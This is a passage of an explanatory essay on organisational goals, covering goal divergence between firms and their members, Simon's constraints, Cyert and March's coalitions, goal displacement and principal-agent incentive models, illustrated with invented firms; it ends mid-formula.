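# Whether a firm can have goals its members do not share, and whether that makes it an agent

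## What it means for a firm to have a goal of its own

A firm is an organisation that makes or sells goods or services. The law usually treats it as a single party with its own property, contracts and debts. People talk about firms much as they talk about persons, saying that an airline wants more transatlantic passengers or that a bank is trying to get out of mortgages. Organisation theorists, economists, philosophers and lawyers have all asked whether such sentences describe anything beyond what the owners, managers and employees want. The question gets harder when a firm keeps doing something that few or none of those people would choose.

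Richard Cyert and James March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a founding work of modern organisation theory, that people have goals but collectivities of people do not. Yet the same book has a chapter titled "Organizational goals". Linder and Foss (2018) point out in *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* that Cyert and March thought making sense of goals at the level of the organisation was the central problem for any theory that predicts business decisions. Other writers relied even more heavily on the idea that organisations have goals. The sociologist Talcott Parsons made orientation towards a specific goal the defining feature of an organisation. The economist Friedrich Hayek used the pursuit of a specific goal to distinguish organisations, which people design, from markets, which develop without a designer.

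The commonsense objection, in Linder and Foss's account, is that a collective goal is at best shorthand for a complicated process in which many individuals pursue their own goals and affect one another. That may be right, but the shorthand could still stand for a goal that all the members have in mind. A standard definition from the 1960s described a formal organisation as people making a concerted effort towards a common and explicitly recognised goal. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans*, did not fully accept this definition because he suspected, as the organisation theorist Herbert Simon had before him, that people inside organisations rarely understand the organisation's goals in the same way. If so, a firm's goal has to be something other than a goal that all its members have in mind.

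### One invented lender

A hypothetical lender, Tarnside, has forty branches. Its shareholders are mostly retired people from the district who want a steady dividend and would like their neighbours to be treated decently. Its directors once wrote a mission statement about improving customers' financial welfare. Its employees want secure jobs. Head office ranks and pays each branch manager by the number of new accounts the branch opens, and the branches open a great many, including some for customers who have no use for them.

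A *member* of Tarnside is anyone who takes part in its decisions or work, whether as shareholder, director, manager or employee. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling 1976), the paper behind much of the modern economics of the corporation, instead describes the firm as a legal fiction that connects contracts among individuals. On that view, it makes little sense to separate what is inside the firm from what is outside, since a customer with an account has a contract with Tarnside just as a teller does. The narrower definition makes it possible to check a claim such as "no member wants this."

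A firm's *stated goal* is the aim that its charter, mission statement or leaders give for it. Management textbooks call these official goals. OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, a section of one such textbook, gives the example of a university that aims to be "the school of first choice". It adds that official goals are usually ambiguous and meant to win acceptance from the groups an organisation depends on. Tarnside's stated goal is customer welfare.

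A firm's stated goal probably won't predict much of what it does. The observation that official goals do not always reflect what drives an organisation's behaviour dates back to the early 1960s, according to the research review *Organizational Goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018). We therefore need a second notion, the *effective goal*, which is the objective that best explains what the firm does and predicts how it would adjust if circumstances changed. For Tarnside, the first guess would be growth in the number of accounts. *Organizational Goals* defines organisational goals as desired outcomes that can guide action and serve to appraise performance. That definition works for many purposes, but "desired" raises the question of who does the desiring, which is in dispute here. The effective goal avoids this question because we identify it from the firm's conduct alone.

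A member's *personal goal* is what he or she wants, for themselves or for the world, apart from the job. A *role goal* is what a member pursues because the position requires or rewards it. A Tarnside branch manager may want to be home by six and to see the customers do well, and still spend the day on new accounts. Morrison and Mota, in *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, give a sharper example of a doctor whose views on birth control differ from her hospital's. She has to treat patients according to the hospital's position rather than her own so that patients and colleagues can plan around the hospital's commitments. They describe her as acting as if she had loaded the hospital's beliefs and intentions into her own mind. They present this as a technical observation about how organisations work and discuss its moral side separately.

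### Goals and mere outcomes

When behaviour is directed at a goal, blocking one way of getting the result leads to another way being found. A traffic jam doesn't meet this test. No driver wants the jam or is trying to create it, and if half the cars turned off, no one would send replacements. The jam may recur, but that doesn't make it a goal. When a busy road is widened, the jam often comes back, but only because quicker journeys attract more drivers. If the city charges drivers enough to use the road, the jam goes away, and no search begins for another way to restore it.

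Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, calls the capacity to pursue one goal across many different situations purposive flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it adapts only to changes in the sun's angle, and Pettit thinks this is too little for it to count as an agent. A simple robot built to set fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table is more flexible, because it has to register the size, shape and position of each object and change its movements accordingly.

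Pettit's most useful example is a group of strangers on a beach who see a child in danger and form a human chain into the water. Unlike in the jam, everyone aims at the result, and the strangers do act together. But nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. A corporation, a church or a club has procedures for working out how to pursue its purposes when the situation changes, so there is, within limits, a fact about what it would have done.

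Jensen and Meckling put firms on the other side of this line. They hold that a firm's behaviour, like a market's, results from a process that brings the conflicting objectives of many individuals into balance. They write that people seldom describe the wheat market as an individual but often make the mistake of treating organisations "as if they were persons with motivations and intentions". On their view, the flood of accounts at Tarnside would be something like the price of wheat.

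Changing Tarnside's circumstances would give some evidence on this. Suppose a regulator forbids branches to open an account without a separate signed form. If the number of accounts falls and stays down because most of the surplus came from a box that customers forgot to untick, the accounts were a by-product. Suppose instead that tellers start collecting signatures at loan renewals, the marketing department offers a gift with each new account, and the directors pay for a telephone campaign, so the number recovers through methods nobody had used before. A total that recovers after each obstacle, by whatever means are still open, looks much less like the price of wheat, which moves after a bad harvest but does not keep returning to a particular level.

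The same method can separate a goal from a means to it. Kotlar and colleagues note that researchers distinguish organisational goals from measurable targets, and the branch quota is clearly a target. Suppose dormant accounts begin to cost Tarnside more than they bring in. If the directors scrap the ranking within a few months, profit better describes the effective goal, and accounts were a means to it. If they keep the ranking for years while the accounts lose money, growth in accounts is the better description. An observer who has seen only years when the accounts were profitable cannot tell which is the goal, since both fit the record equally well. This seriously limits the method in practice, because observers cannot arrange such a test when they need one. Kotlar and colleagues describe the measurement of organisational goals as still largely unresolved.

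It can also be hard to tell whether the firm is pursuing a goal or only its members are. Tarnside's total could recover just because forty branch managers each defended their own ranking, and the total would then be the sum of forty smaller pursuits. Adjustments that no branch manager controls would be better evidence that the firm has a goal, for instance if the directors redesigned the ranking whenever it stopped producing accounts. Even then, a person makes each adjustment as part of their job, and philosophers disagree about whether the firm does anything beyond what these people do.

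### How far a goal can diverge, and from what

*Divergence* is a difference between a firm's effective goal and its members' goals. It is weak if the effective goal differs from some members' goals and strong if it differs from every member's.

Weak divergence is almost inevitable. Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition whose parties each bring their own goals. In the later literature that Kotlar and colleagues review, shareholders typically favour profit, top managers growth (especially when they own little of the firm), operations managers productivity, and product managers quality. Whatever such a firm pursues, someone in it would have preferred something else. Even one person can hold conflicting goals. So we can infer almost nothing about whether Tarnside has a goal of its own from the fact that some of its people dislike what it does.

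Strong divergence, in which no member shares the firm's goal, would be more remarkable, but the claim is easy to refute. If the firm's goal is growth, a single regional director who wants growth for its own sake is enough. When people say that a firm does what nobody in it wants, they generally mean that almost nobody wants it, or that nobody with much influence does.

It matters just as much which of the members' goals go into the comparison.

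| Compared with | Weak divergence | Strong divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal goals | Tellers want secure jobs; one regional director loves growth for its own sake | Nobody, from shareholders to tellers, cares about the number of accounts apart from the job |
| Role goals | Branch managers' pay depends on new accounts; the compliance officer's job is to stop improper ones | No position requires or rewards what the firm steers towards |

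Tarnside, as first described, fits the upper right cell. Nobody there privately cares about the number of accounts, but forty people have jobs that consist largely of raising it. Most complaints about firms with a will of their own are probably about this combination. It isn't mysterious, because each branch manager's job rewards something the manager doesn't privately care about.

A possible case for the lower right cell is another version of Tarnside, in which marketing staff earn bonuses for response rates, credit officers for low defaults and branch planners for low costs per customer. Nobody's job description mentions customers' wealth, but the lender drifts towards rich neighbourhoods. When the local council obliges it to keep a branch in a poor one, the planners cut that branch's opening hours, the credit officters tighten its lending rules, and the poorer customers leave. The lender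 seems to be steering towards something that no position rewards, but the pattern may equally be three by-products of those bonuses that happen to add up. Strong divergence from role goals is very hard to establish, because somebody's job already explains each move.

Many arguments about firms arise because people shift between the kinds of goal in the table. A critic says that nobody at Tarnside wants to load customers with accounts. A defender of the ordinary view answers that forty managers come to work every morning to try. Both are right, because the critic is talking about personal goals and the defender about role goals. Simon's answer to the puzzle, as Linder and Foss report it, was to break organisational goals down into constraints on people in their roles, which are only indirectly related to anyone's personal motives for holding the job. Someone could cite that as proof that a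 firm's goal is nothing more than what individuals do, and someone else as proof that it can be far from what individuals want, but the two readings are compatible.

It is also a mistake to treat the mission statement as evidence of what the members want. Tarnside's conduct does not match its stated goal, which shows that the mission statement is a poor guide, but not that the firm's goals differ from anyone's. The directors might have wanted growth in accounts from the start and written about customer welfare because it sounded better.

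A third confusion is between wanting something as a means and sharing it as a goal. A teller who wants to keep her job has a reason to hope that her branch meets its quota, but under the definitions above she does not personally share that goal, because her interest in the quota would end the day she found other work. Pettit makes a related distinction with a mountaineer who knows that a climb endangers his health but does not aim to endanger it. Pettit holds that people who sustain a group's activity must at least foresee that they contribute to it, but that they need not have had an acceptable alternative. Workers who would otherwise starve have no real choice about taking a job, though they will probably take it willingly if the terms are generous and unwillingly if the terms are exploitative.

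### Divergence, direction and agency

A firm raises three separate questions: whether it is goal-directed at all, whether its effective goal differs from its members' goals, and whether it is an agent. The question about direction has to come first, because a firm that isn't directed at anything has no effective goal to compare with anyone's. People tend to start instead by noticing a firm doing what its members would not choose. They conclude that it must be after something, and then begin to speak of it as a being with a will. But a gap between results and wishes can exist without any goal, as in a traffic jam, which is contrary to the wishes of everyone in it and is not directed at anything. Being goal-directed doesn't make something an agent either, at least on Pettit's view, which counts a sunflower as directed at something but not as an agent.

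A group can be an agent without having goals that differ from its members' goals. Pettit counts social clubs among *group agents*, groups that themselves have goals and beliefs and act on them, and a walking club may do exactly what every member would like. If such a club is an agent, that is because of how it is organised to act, whether or not its members like what it does. So a gap between a firm's goals and its members' goals cannot be part of what "agent" means. Such a gap might still be evidence that a firm is an agent, but that more modest claim needs its own argument.

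Economists and philosophers use the word "agent" differently. Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people, the principals, engage another person, the agent, to perform a service on their behalf and give that person some authority to decide. The *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting the agent to pursue the principals' aims. For Pettit, an agent is a system that reliably forms beliefs and reliably acts on them to fulfil its desires. An economist would call Tarnside's chief executive the agent and its shareholders the principals, and would not need to call the lender itself an agent. A philosopher assumes that the chief executive, as a person, is an agent, and asks whether Tarnside is one too.

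A single text can rely on one of the two usages while rejecting the other for firms. Jensen and Meckling write about agents throughout, but their "agency theory" does not treat the firm itself as an agent. They deny that the firm is an individual, and they object even to asking what its *objective function* should be (the formula that ranks outcomes and that economists model a decision-maker as maximising), because asking this already means treating the firm as a person.

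## How organisation theory explains the goals of organisations

Jensen and Meckling declined to ask what a firm's objective function is. Twelve years earlier, Herbert Simon had worked out how to talk about an organisation's goal without assuming an objective function or a collective mind. His article *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) begins with how one person makes a decision.

### Goals as sets of constraints

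In Simon's example of choosing a diet, the distinction between goal and constraint is partly arbitrary. Someone who wants to eat cheaply must consider calories, vitamins and minerals as well as prices. Textbooks write this problem as minimising cost subject to nutritional constraints, which makes low cost look like the goal. But suppose protein is the only nutrient that matters, and the cheapest diet with 60 grams of it costs £2 a day. Then 60 grams is also the most protein anyone can get for £2, since a shopper who got more could buy slightly less of everything and still have 60 grams for under £2. A shopper would buy the same basket either way, so nobody can tell from it whether the aim was to minimise the cost of 60 grams of protein or to get the most protein for £2.

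Most decisions involve many requirements, and Simon doubted that people maximise anything when they decide. He thought they look for an option that is good enough on every requirement, which he called *satisficing*. If gᵢ(x) is how well an action x does on requirement i, and bᵢ is the lowest acceptable score, then x is acceptable when gᵢ(x) ≥ bᵢ for every i. Simon proposed treating the whole list of requirements as the goal, instead of picking one and calling the others constraints.

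He allowed that one requirement may still stand out, either because it connects to the decision-maker's motives or because it guides the search for options. One architect may sketch a house with the budget in mind and then check the sketch for light and floor space, while another may start from the light and check the budget afterwards. If the requirements are loose, the two will probably design different houses. If only a few designs meet the requirements, the starting point hardly matters.

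A firm divides its decisions among many people, and each person's role has its own requirements. A credit officer at Tarnside might have to keep defaults below 2%, follow the lending rules and answer every applicant within five days. Making a profit isn't one of her requirements. Simon thought that profit may play no direct part in most of the decisions people make in a business. It still affects the credit officer's decisions indirectly if somebody higher up chose the 2% limit with profit in mind. On this account, an organisational goal is the set of constraints on the people in the relevant roles. Because most organisations are hierarchies, Simon thought it reasonable to use "organisational goal" mainly for the constraints on roles near the top.

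In *Administrative Behavior*, which the essay *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* discusses at length, Simon defined an organisation as a pattern of communications and relations from which members get many of the goals and assumptions behind their decisions. This reverses the usual picture, in which members bring goals to an organisation and the organisation somehow adds them up. Greve's *Structuring the situation* distinguishes the goals that organisations assign to people from those that people take up voluntarily.

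To explain why anyone accepts such an assignment, Simon used an idea from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote on management in the 1930s. Participants stay as long as the inducements are worth more to them than the contributions the organisation asks for. The credit officer's salary, colleagues and short commute explain why she took the job and hasn't left, but they need not affect her decision to refuse a particular loan. She would refuse it whatever she planned to do with her salary. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) recalled comparing administration to play-acting, where a good actor's task is to know the role and play it. An actor's reasons for taking a part, such as needing money for rent, don't explain what the character does in the play.

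People never fully separate their personal motives from the decisions they make in their roles. A loan officer who hopes for promotion may go easy on the loans her manager likes, and firms often tie pay to results so that personal motives will influence decisions. But on Simon's account, a firm's goals can differ from everyone's personal goals as long as enough people find the job worth having and do it roughly as the role prescribes. This difference is not evidence that the firm has a will beyond the roles.

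Simon's account is weaker at explaining how separate lists of constraints give the whole firm a direction. *Administrative Behavior* describes a hierarchy in which top executives divide general aims into tasks for the people below them. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* objects that Simon took for granted that planning and authority would produce a coherent result, and left out mixed motives and conflicts between units. The essay suggests that organisations are more often rational locally and "rarely coherent over the whole organization". Mohr (1973), in *The Concept of Organizational Goal*, also found the attempts by Simon and others to do without a goal concept unconvincing in important respects. An effective goal has to predict which constraint the firm will relax when it can't meet them all, and a list of constraints only defines which actions are acceptable.

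### A coalition that never settles its differences

Cyert and March started from the conflicts that Simon had mostly set aside. In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Gibbons (2019) says that Simon asked how organisations manage to be more rational than their members, who have limited knowledge and attention, while March asked why organisations are often less rational than their members. Gibbons thinks that both happen, and that March's question is the more useful one for understanding real organisations.

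Cyert and March argue that the parties to the coalition that makes up a firm never fully agree. *Side payments* keep them together. The term comes from bargaining theory and means what one party gives another in return for support, which can be money, authority, personal treatment or a commitment about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organisations rather than finance and accounting. The promise also settles what the school will try to do, which is why Cyert and March regarded side payments as the central process by which an organisation's goals are specified.

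According to Gibbons, the parties don't pay each other in cash because people often can't write a contract about decisions inside a firm. If they could specify everything in advance, they might as well buy what they need on the market. A dean, for example, can't sell an enforceable right to ten years of hiring in strategy, but he can make a promise that his supporters will hold him to.

Kotlar and colleagues list the dimensions along which firms set goals through such bargaining: production, inventory, sales, market share and profitability. At a hypothetical radiator manufacturer, for example, three departments have to agree on how many models to make, and each model kept in stock ties up £200,000.

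| Department | First choice | Insists on |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 14 models, all in stock | At least 8 models, all in stock |
| Production | 4 models, so that machines rarely need resetting | At most 10 models |
| Finance | No stock | At most £1.8 million in stock |

Eight models tie up £1.6 million and nine tie up £1.8 million. A tenth would exceed finance's limit, so eight and nine are the only numbers everyone can accept. Sales will probably propose nine if it drafts the plan, and production or finance will probably propose eight. Neither number is any department's first choice. This is also a case of Simon's tight constraints, since the result barely depends on who drafts the plan.

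It would be a mistake to call this strong divergence. Two friends who eat at a restaurant that neither likes best have compromised, and nobody would credit the pair with a taste of its own for that restaurant. Each department's role goal went into the radiator policy as a limit on what the others could get. There is probably also a managing director whose job is to find a plan that all three can live with, and the nine-model policy is then that person's role goal. (Majority voting can produce stranger results, in which a group commits itself to a position that most of its members reject.)

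The example so far is static, but Cyert and March were more interested in how a firm behaves over time. To explain this, they used *aspiration levels*, the targets that people adjust in light of past results. Managers leave policy alone while results meet the targets. When results fall short, managers look for a remedy to that particular problem without reopening the whole plan.

Suppose radiator sales fall short one autumn. Management focuses on sales and agrees to the eleven models the sales department wants, and stock rises to £2.2 million. In the spring, finance reports that stock is over the firm's limit, so management turns to stock and cuts it to £150,000 per model, or £1.65 million in total. Deliveries then slow, customers complain, and the sales department is unhappy again. Meanwhile production, which had insisted on ten models, has been resetting its machines for eleven, and management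 will turn to that problem later. Cyert and March called this *sequential attention to goals*. It lets a firm pursue conflicting targets without anyone deciding between them, an outcome they described as a quasi-resolution of conflict.

This is easier when an organisation has plenty of spare resources, which Cyert and March call *slack*, such as stock beyond what customers require, loose budgets, or more staff than the work needs. In a good year the radiator firm can afford £2.2 million of stock and nobody brings up the limit. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, notes that how hard an organisation searches for alternatives depends partly on variations in slack, and that its goals may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading them off. Somebody would have to set a rate to trade a year of delay for one customer against a day of machine resetting,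 but sequential attention lets the firm avoid setting one.

The head of such a firm has less control than an organisation chart suggests. The sales department has reason to inflate its forecasts because it knows they affect the decision, and finance knows this and marks them down. Barnard had already written that good executives don't give orders that people will not obey. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend far more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

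This makes it hard to say what the radiator firm's effective goal is. The firm appears to pursue sales in the autumn and lower stock in the spring. The best description of its goal is probably the set of targets and the order in which managers attend to them. The firm still has a kind of direction, because it responds whenever a result drops below target. But that direction is much less like one person's settled purpose than the phrase "the firm's goal" suggests.

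The evidence supports some parts of this theory better than others. According to Kotlar and colleagues, researchers in this tradition broadly agree that firms introduce new products, enter new markets and spend more on research when performance falls below their chosen goals. Sequential attention is less well established. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, points out that empirical studies had covered at most two goals, where it is obvious which one comes next, and uses the car industry to study what happens with more than two. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* simulates competition between two firms that differ in only one routine, such as how readily a firm adjusts its price when its goals conflict, and traces the effects on profit, market share and cost. Such simulations show what follows from the theory's assumptions, but not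 whether real firms behave that way. The bargaining itself has been studied least. Kotlar and colleagues cite an earlier observation that research on how organisational goals form is far less refined than research at the aggregate level.

### What organisations announce and what they pursue

An organisation's stated goals can differ from the goals it pursues. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied hospitals, introduced the standard terms for this difference in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961). *Official goals* are the goals an organisation states. *Operative goals* are the ends it seeks through its actual operating policies, whatever its official goals may be. For example, two hospitals may both exist officially to heal the sick, while one turns away patients who can't pay and the other builds a research wing.

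Perrow also proposed an explanation of where operative goals come from. Every organisation has to raise capital, win acceptance from the community, find skilled people and coordinate their work. At any time, one of these tasks is harder or more urgent than the others, and the group that can handle it gains the power to set policy. In American hospitals, trustees dominated while the main problem was raising money and winning local support. Doctors gained power as medicine became more technical, and administrators gained it as the number of specialised departments grew.

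In each of these periods some members prevailed over others. A doctor-run hospital that neglects its charity patients does what its doctors want, or at least what they prefer to the alternatives. The divergence between the hospital's goals and its members' goals is weak, and the gap an outsider notices is mostly between the hospital's conduct and its charter.

Official goals have multiplied since Perrow wrote. In *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2023) analysed the letters to shareholders of the 150 largest American companies from 1955 to 2020. Over that period, the average number of goals per letter rose from less than one to more than seven, and by the end almost all the companies proclaimed social and environmental goals. A company can hardly maximise seven things at once, so these goals are easier to understand as constraints in Simon's sense, or as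 commitments to the parties in a coalition.

Companies that announced environmental and social goals did tend to start programmes to pursue them, but Rajan and colleagues found that the effect on outcomes was unclear and that executives' pay still depended overwhelmingly on financial performance. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) examined a well-known 2019 statement in which the heads of more than 180 large American companies committed themselves to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They asked the companies who had approved signing it, and only one of the 48 that answered said that its board had. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives did not expect the statement to change much. An executive could reply that the company had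 already been treating these groups well, but in both cases the signature is poor evidence of a new effective goal.

### Means that become ends

An organisation can also start out pursuing its official goal and then drift away from it. Sociologists call this *goal displacement*, a term the classic studies use for several different processes.

Robert Michels, in *Political Parties* (1911), studied the socialist parties and trade unions of Europe before the First World War, above all the German Social Democrats. They had built large organisations to bring about radical social change, and these needed full-time officials. The officials became better than ordinary members at running meetings, newspapers and finances, and they depended on the party for their living and their standing. A confrontation with the state might have destroyed the party, so the leaders grew cautious, and preserving the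 organisation gradually replaced radical change as the goal. Many rank-and-file members still wanted that change, but the new goal largely suited the leaders. Michels explained the shift by the leaders' interests and their control of the party apparatus.

Robert Merton argued in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) that bureaucracies train people to follow rules so reliably that following them becomes a value in its own right, even where it defeats the purpose of the rule. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The authorities refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five years without a break. He had left to join Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica.

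This looks like a better candidate for strong divergence, since it is hard to imagine that any official wanted to keep Balchen out. But nothing suggests that the office was trying to exclude him either. If a lawyer had found an exemption for expeditions, the clerks would presumably have stamped his papers without looking for another reason to refuse him. His exclusion was a mere outcome, like the traffic jam. The office was trying to comply with its rules, and that was the role goal of everybody in it.

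Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor river basin. To get the local support it needed, the agency let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies run its farm programme. Selznick called this *co-optation*. These groups used their position to favour better-off farmers. The agency ended up opposing other federal bodies that were trying to help poor tenants, and gave up its policy of keeping a belt of public land around its reservoirs.

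Selznick's case is more interesting than one in which leaders simply pursue their own interests, because the agency's leaders did not intend any of this. They made a concession to protect the rest of their programme, and the concession then changed the programme. In Cyert and March's terms, the concession was a side payment in the form of policy, and it specified a goal. But the agricultural interests wanted the result and had become participants in the agency's decisions, so the divergence between the agency's goals and its participants' goals was again weak.

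The most famous case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which adopted new goals after succeeding at its first. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio. Volunteers in local chapters raised money in an annual campaign, the March of Dimes, to pay for patient care and research, including Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955 a large trial showed that the vaccine worked. The sociologist David Sills, who was studying the foundation's volunteers at the time, argued in *The Volunteers* (1957) that it was well placed to find a new purpose, partly because many volunteers valued the organisation for more than its work against polio. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis, and it later concentrated on birth defects.

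If the foundation's only goal in practice had been to fight polio, it should have closed once the remaining vaccinations and patient care were finished. Its new programme fits better with the goal of survival, but it fits equally well with the goal of using a superb fund-raising network against childhood diseases, and it is hard to tell from the record which goal explains it. The foundation's response to an offer from another charity to take over the network and run it better might have shown which, since a foundation that cared only about the children should have accepted.

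Clark and Wilson, political scientists who published a theory of incentives in organisations in 1961, predicted changes of purpose like this one by assuming that an executive's function is to perpetuate the group. They distinguished material incentives, such as pay, from "solidary" ones, such as the company of other members, and "purposive" ones, which come from the cause itself. A vaccine takes away much of a polio volunteer's purposive incentive, but the volunteer can still enjoy running the local campaign with friends every January, and a new cause can replace the old one. This explains how the foundation survived without assuming that it had a wish to survive that its members did not share. Its officers, its staff and many of its volunteers had reasons to keep it going, so survival was a goal for many members even though it was not why they had joined.

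### Goals as shared beliefs

A more recent account draws on *social ontology*, the branch of philosophy that studies things such as money, marriages and job titles, which exist because people believe in them and act accordingly. A banknote has value because each person expects others to accept it. Similarly, on this account, an organisation has a goal when enough of its decision-makers believe it does, believe that the others believe it too, and act on that belief. A chief executive can create a goal by declaring it, much as a registrar can create a marriage, as long as people recognise their authority to do so. This answers Cyert and March's worry about collectivities with goals, since only individuals hold the beliefs involved.

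Only decision-makers need to have the belief. People who fill a role can serve the goal without knowing it, because somebody else designed the role to contribute. The account describes three ways members come to serve a goal. Some find it inspiring and adopt it as their own. Others feel obliged to serve it because they accepted a position that carries the duty. The rest do a task for pay without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve, as a courier does when delivering a parcel. An organisation can therefore pursue a goal that most of its members neither share nor know about. In an extreme case, a villain could hire contractors to build parts of a doomsday device and be the only person who knew what the parts were for.

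This account fits many firms well. It also allows for matters of degree, since decision-makers may share a vague idea of the goal or split into factions with clear but incompatible ideas. If the factions are equally strong, there is no further fact about which of them has the goal right.

The account does less well with an effective goal that nobody believes the firm has. Suppose Tarnside's directors sincerely think the lender exists to improve its customers' finances, and have never discussed growth in accounts as an aim. Yet whenever the number of new accounts drops, they approve a new campaign or adjust the branch ranking, each time for some local reason, and the number recovers. On this view, customer welfare can't be the goal because the directors' belief in it guides none of their decisions, and neither can growth in accounts, because no decision-maker believes it is the goal. Tarnside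 then has no goal, even though anyone who assumed it was trying to gain accounts would predict its behaviour rather well.

That is awkward, because the account also relies on prediction. It calls organisational goals real, even though they depend on what people believe, because assuming such goals is often the simplest way to explain and predict what an organisation does. By that standard, growth in accounts is as real a goal as one the chief executive announces at the annual meeting. The two parts of the account conflict only when decision-makers don't know what their firm is pursuing. Shared belief is better understood as one way a firm comes to have a direction than as what having a direction consists of.

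A defender could answer that such cases will be rare, because people with real discretion who don't know the firm's goal, or are mistaken about it, will keep making choices that work against it. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) provides some indirect support. It used about 500,000 survey responses from employees of American companies and found that a strong sense of purpose alone had no relation to financial performance. Companies later performed better when employees had both a strong sense of purpose and clear direction from management. The views of middle managers and professional staff accounted for this, rather than those of senior executives or hourly workers. Middle managers and professionals make decisions and need to know what those decisions are for. The result is a correlation, though, and it concerns how well companies perform,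 not whether they have a goal.

The defender's answer is most convincing for complicated projects such as building a bridge, where the engineers have to agree on where it should go. Opening accounts requires far less common understanding, because a ranking and a pay scheme can get forty branch managers to pursue new accounts even if none of them has a view about what Tarnside is for. If someone then showed the directors ten years of minutes, they might agree that the lender had been pursuing accounts all along. But on the shared-belief view, Tarnside could not have had that goal before the directors agreed.

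## How delegation and pay change what a firm pursues

Ranking branches by new accounts can make forty managers pursue accounts that none of them cares about. Economists usually discuss such schemes as an answer to the principal-agent problem, since pay can bring a delegate's aims closer to those of whoever hired them. But a pay scheme can also leave a firm pursuing something neither side wanted, even when the scheme's designer made no mistake.

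### The owner who sells half the firm

Jensen and Meckling's model starts with a manager who owns his whole firm. Suppose the firm would be worth £1 million if he spent nothing on perks such as a grand office, and each pound he spends on them lowers its value by a pound. He values perks costing F thousand pounds at 20√F thousand pounds, so each extra pound of perks pleases him less than the one before. He stops at £100,000, where the last pound buys exactly a pound's worth of pleasure, which leaves the firm worth £900,000.

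When an owner who runs his own firm sells some of his shares, the other shareholders pay part of the cost of perks such as his office. In Jensen and Meckling's example, a manager who keeps 95% of the shares pays 95% of the cost of his perks. An owner who keeps only half pays 50p of each pound, so he keeps spending until the last pound buys him only 50p worth of pleasure. If he reaches that point at £400,000, the value of the firm falls to £600,000.

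Buyers don't lose by this if they can foresee what he'll do, because they'll pay only £300,000 for half the firm, not £450,000. He then has £300,000 in cash and a half share worth another £300,000. In general, if he keeps a fraction α of a firm that will be worth V′ after the sale, his wealth is (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′, so he bears the whole fall in value himself, which here is £300,000. The larger perks offset £200,000 of that, because they are worth £400,000 to him and the smaller ones were worth £200,000. Selling half the firm therefore costs him £100,000 overall, and he'll do it only if he has a good enough use for the cash.

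He would therefore pay up to £100,000 to convince buyers that he'll keep his perks at the old level, perhaps by submitting to an outside audit. Jensen and Meckling call an agent's spending on such guarantees *bonding*. *Monitoring* is what the principals spend on watching and controlling the agent, including through budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes. However much the two sides spend, the agent's decisions will still differ somewhat from those that would be best for the principals, and the *residual loss* is the money value of that difference. Agency costs are the sum of bonding, monitoring and residual loss. In the example, nobody monitors or bonds, so the only agency cost is the residual loss of £300,000.

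Jensen and Meckling thought that a manager with a small stake also has less reason to take on the trouble and worry of finding new ventures, and that this conflict is probably more important than the one over perks. They called the public company "an awesome social invention", as an essay in ProMarket points out, though many readers have taken their paper as an attack on companies with outside shareholders. They thought that founders had good reason to keep agency costs down because, as in the example, high costs lower the price at which they can sell.

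The model describes a conflict between members, so it shows only weak divergence. The shareholders want the firm to be worth more, and the manager wants a well-furnished office. If the firm spends too much on carpets, the manager's taste explains it, and we don't need to attribute that taste to the firm. We would expect this from writers who regard the firm as a legal fiction. The less familiar results appear when the owners try to solve the problem by paying for performance.

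### Rewarding what can be counted

Economic models in 1991 implied that employers should offer strong incentives, yet most employees received a fixed wage, even in jobs where the employer could measure output quite well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this by noting that most jobs contain several tasks and an employer can usually measure only some of them. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover.

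Their worker will willingly put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage, and he doesn't mind how he divides it between tasks. Suppose an adviser at Tarnside is content to work 40 hours a week, and the value of the week to the lender is the number of hours spent selling accounts multiplied by the number spent finding out what customers need. On a fixed salary, the adviser divides the time as head office asks, 20 hours to each, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400. Then head office adds a small bonus for each new account. Selling now pays extra, so the adviser spends the whole week on it. Even if the bonus persuades the adviser to work 50 hours, the value of the week falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

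Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract when a worker's measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the same effort and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. The result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk, although earlier theories had treated workers' dislike of risk as the main reason for keeping incentives weak.

When the tasks compete less completely, a bonus may be worth paying. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly, the best rate of pay for it is

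α = B₁ − kB₂

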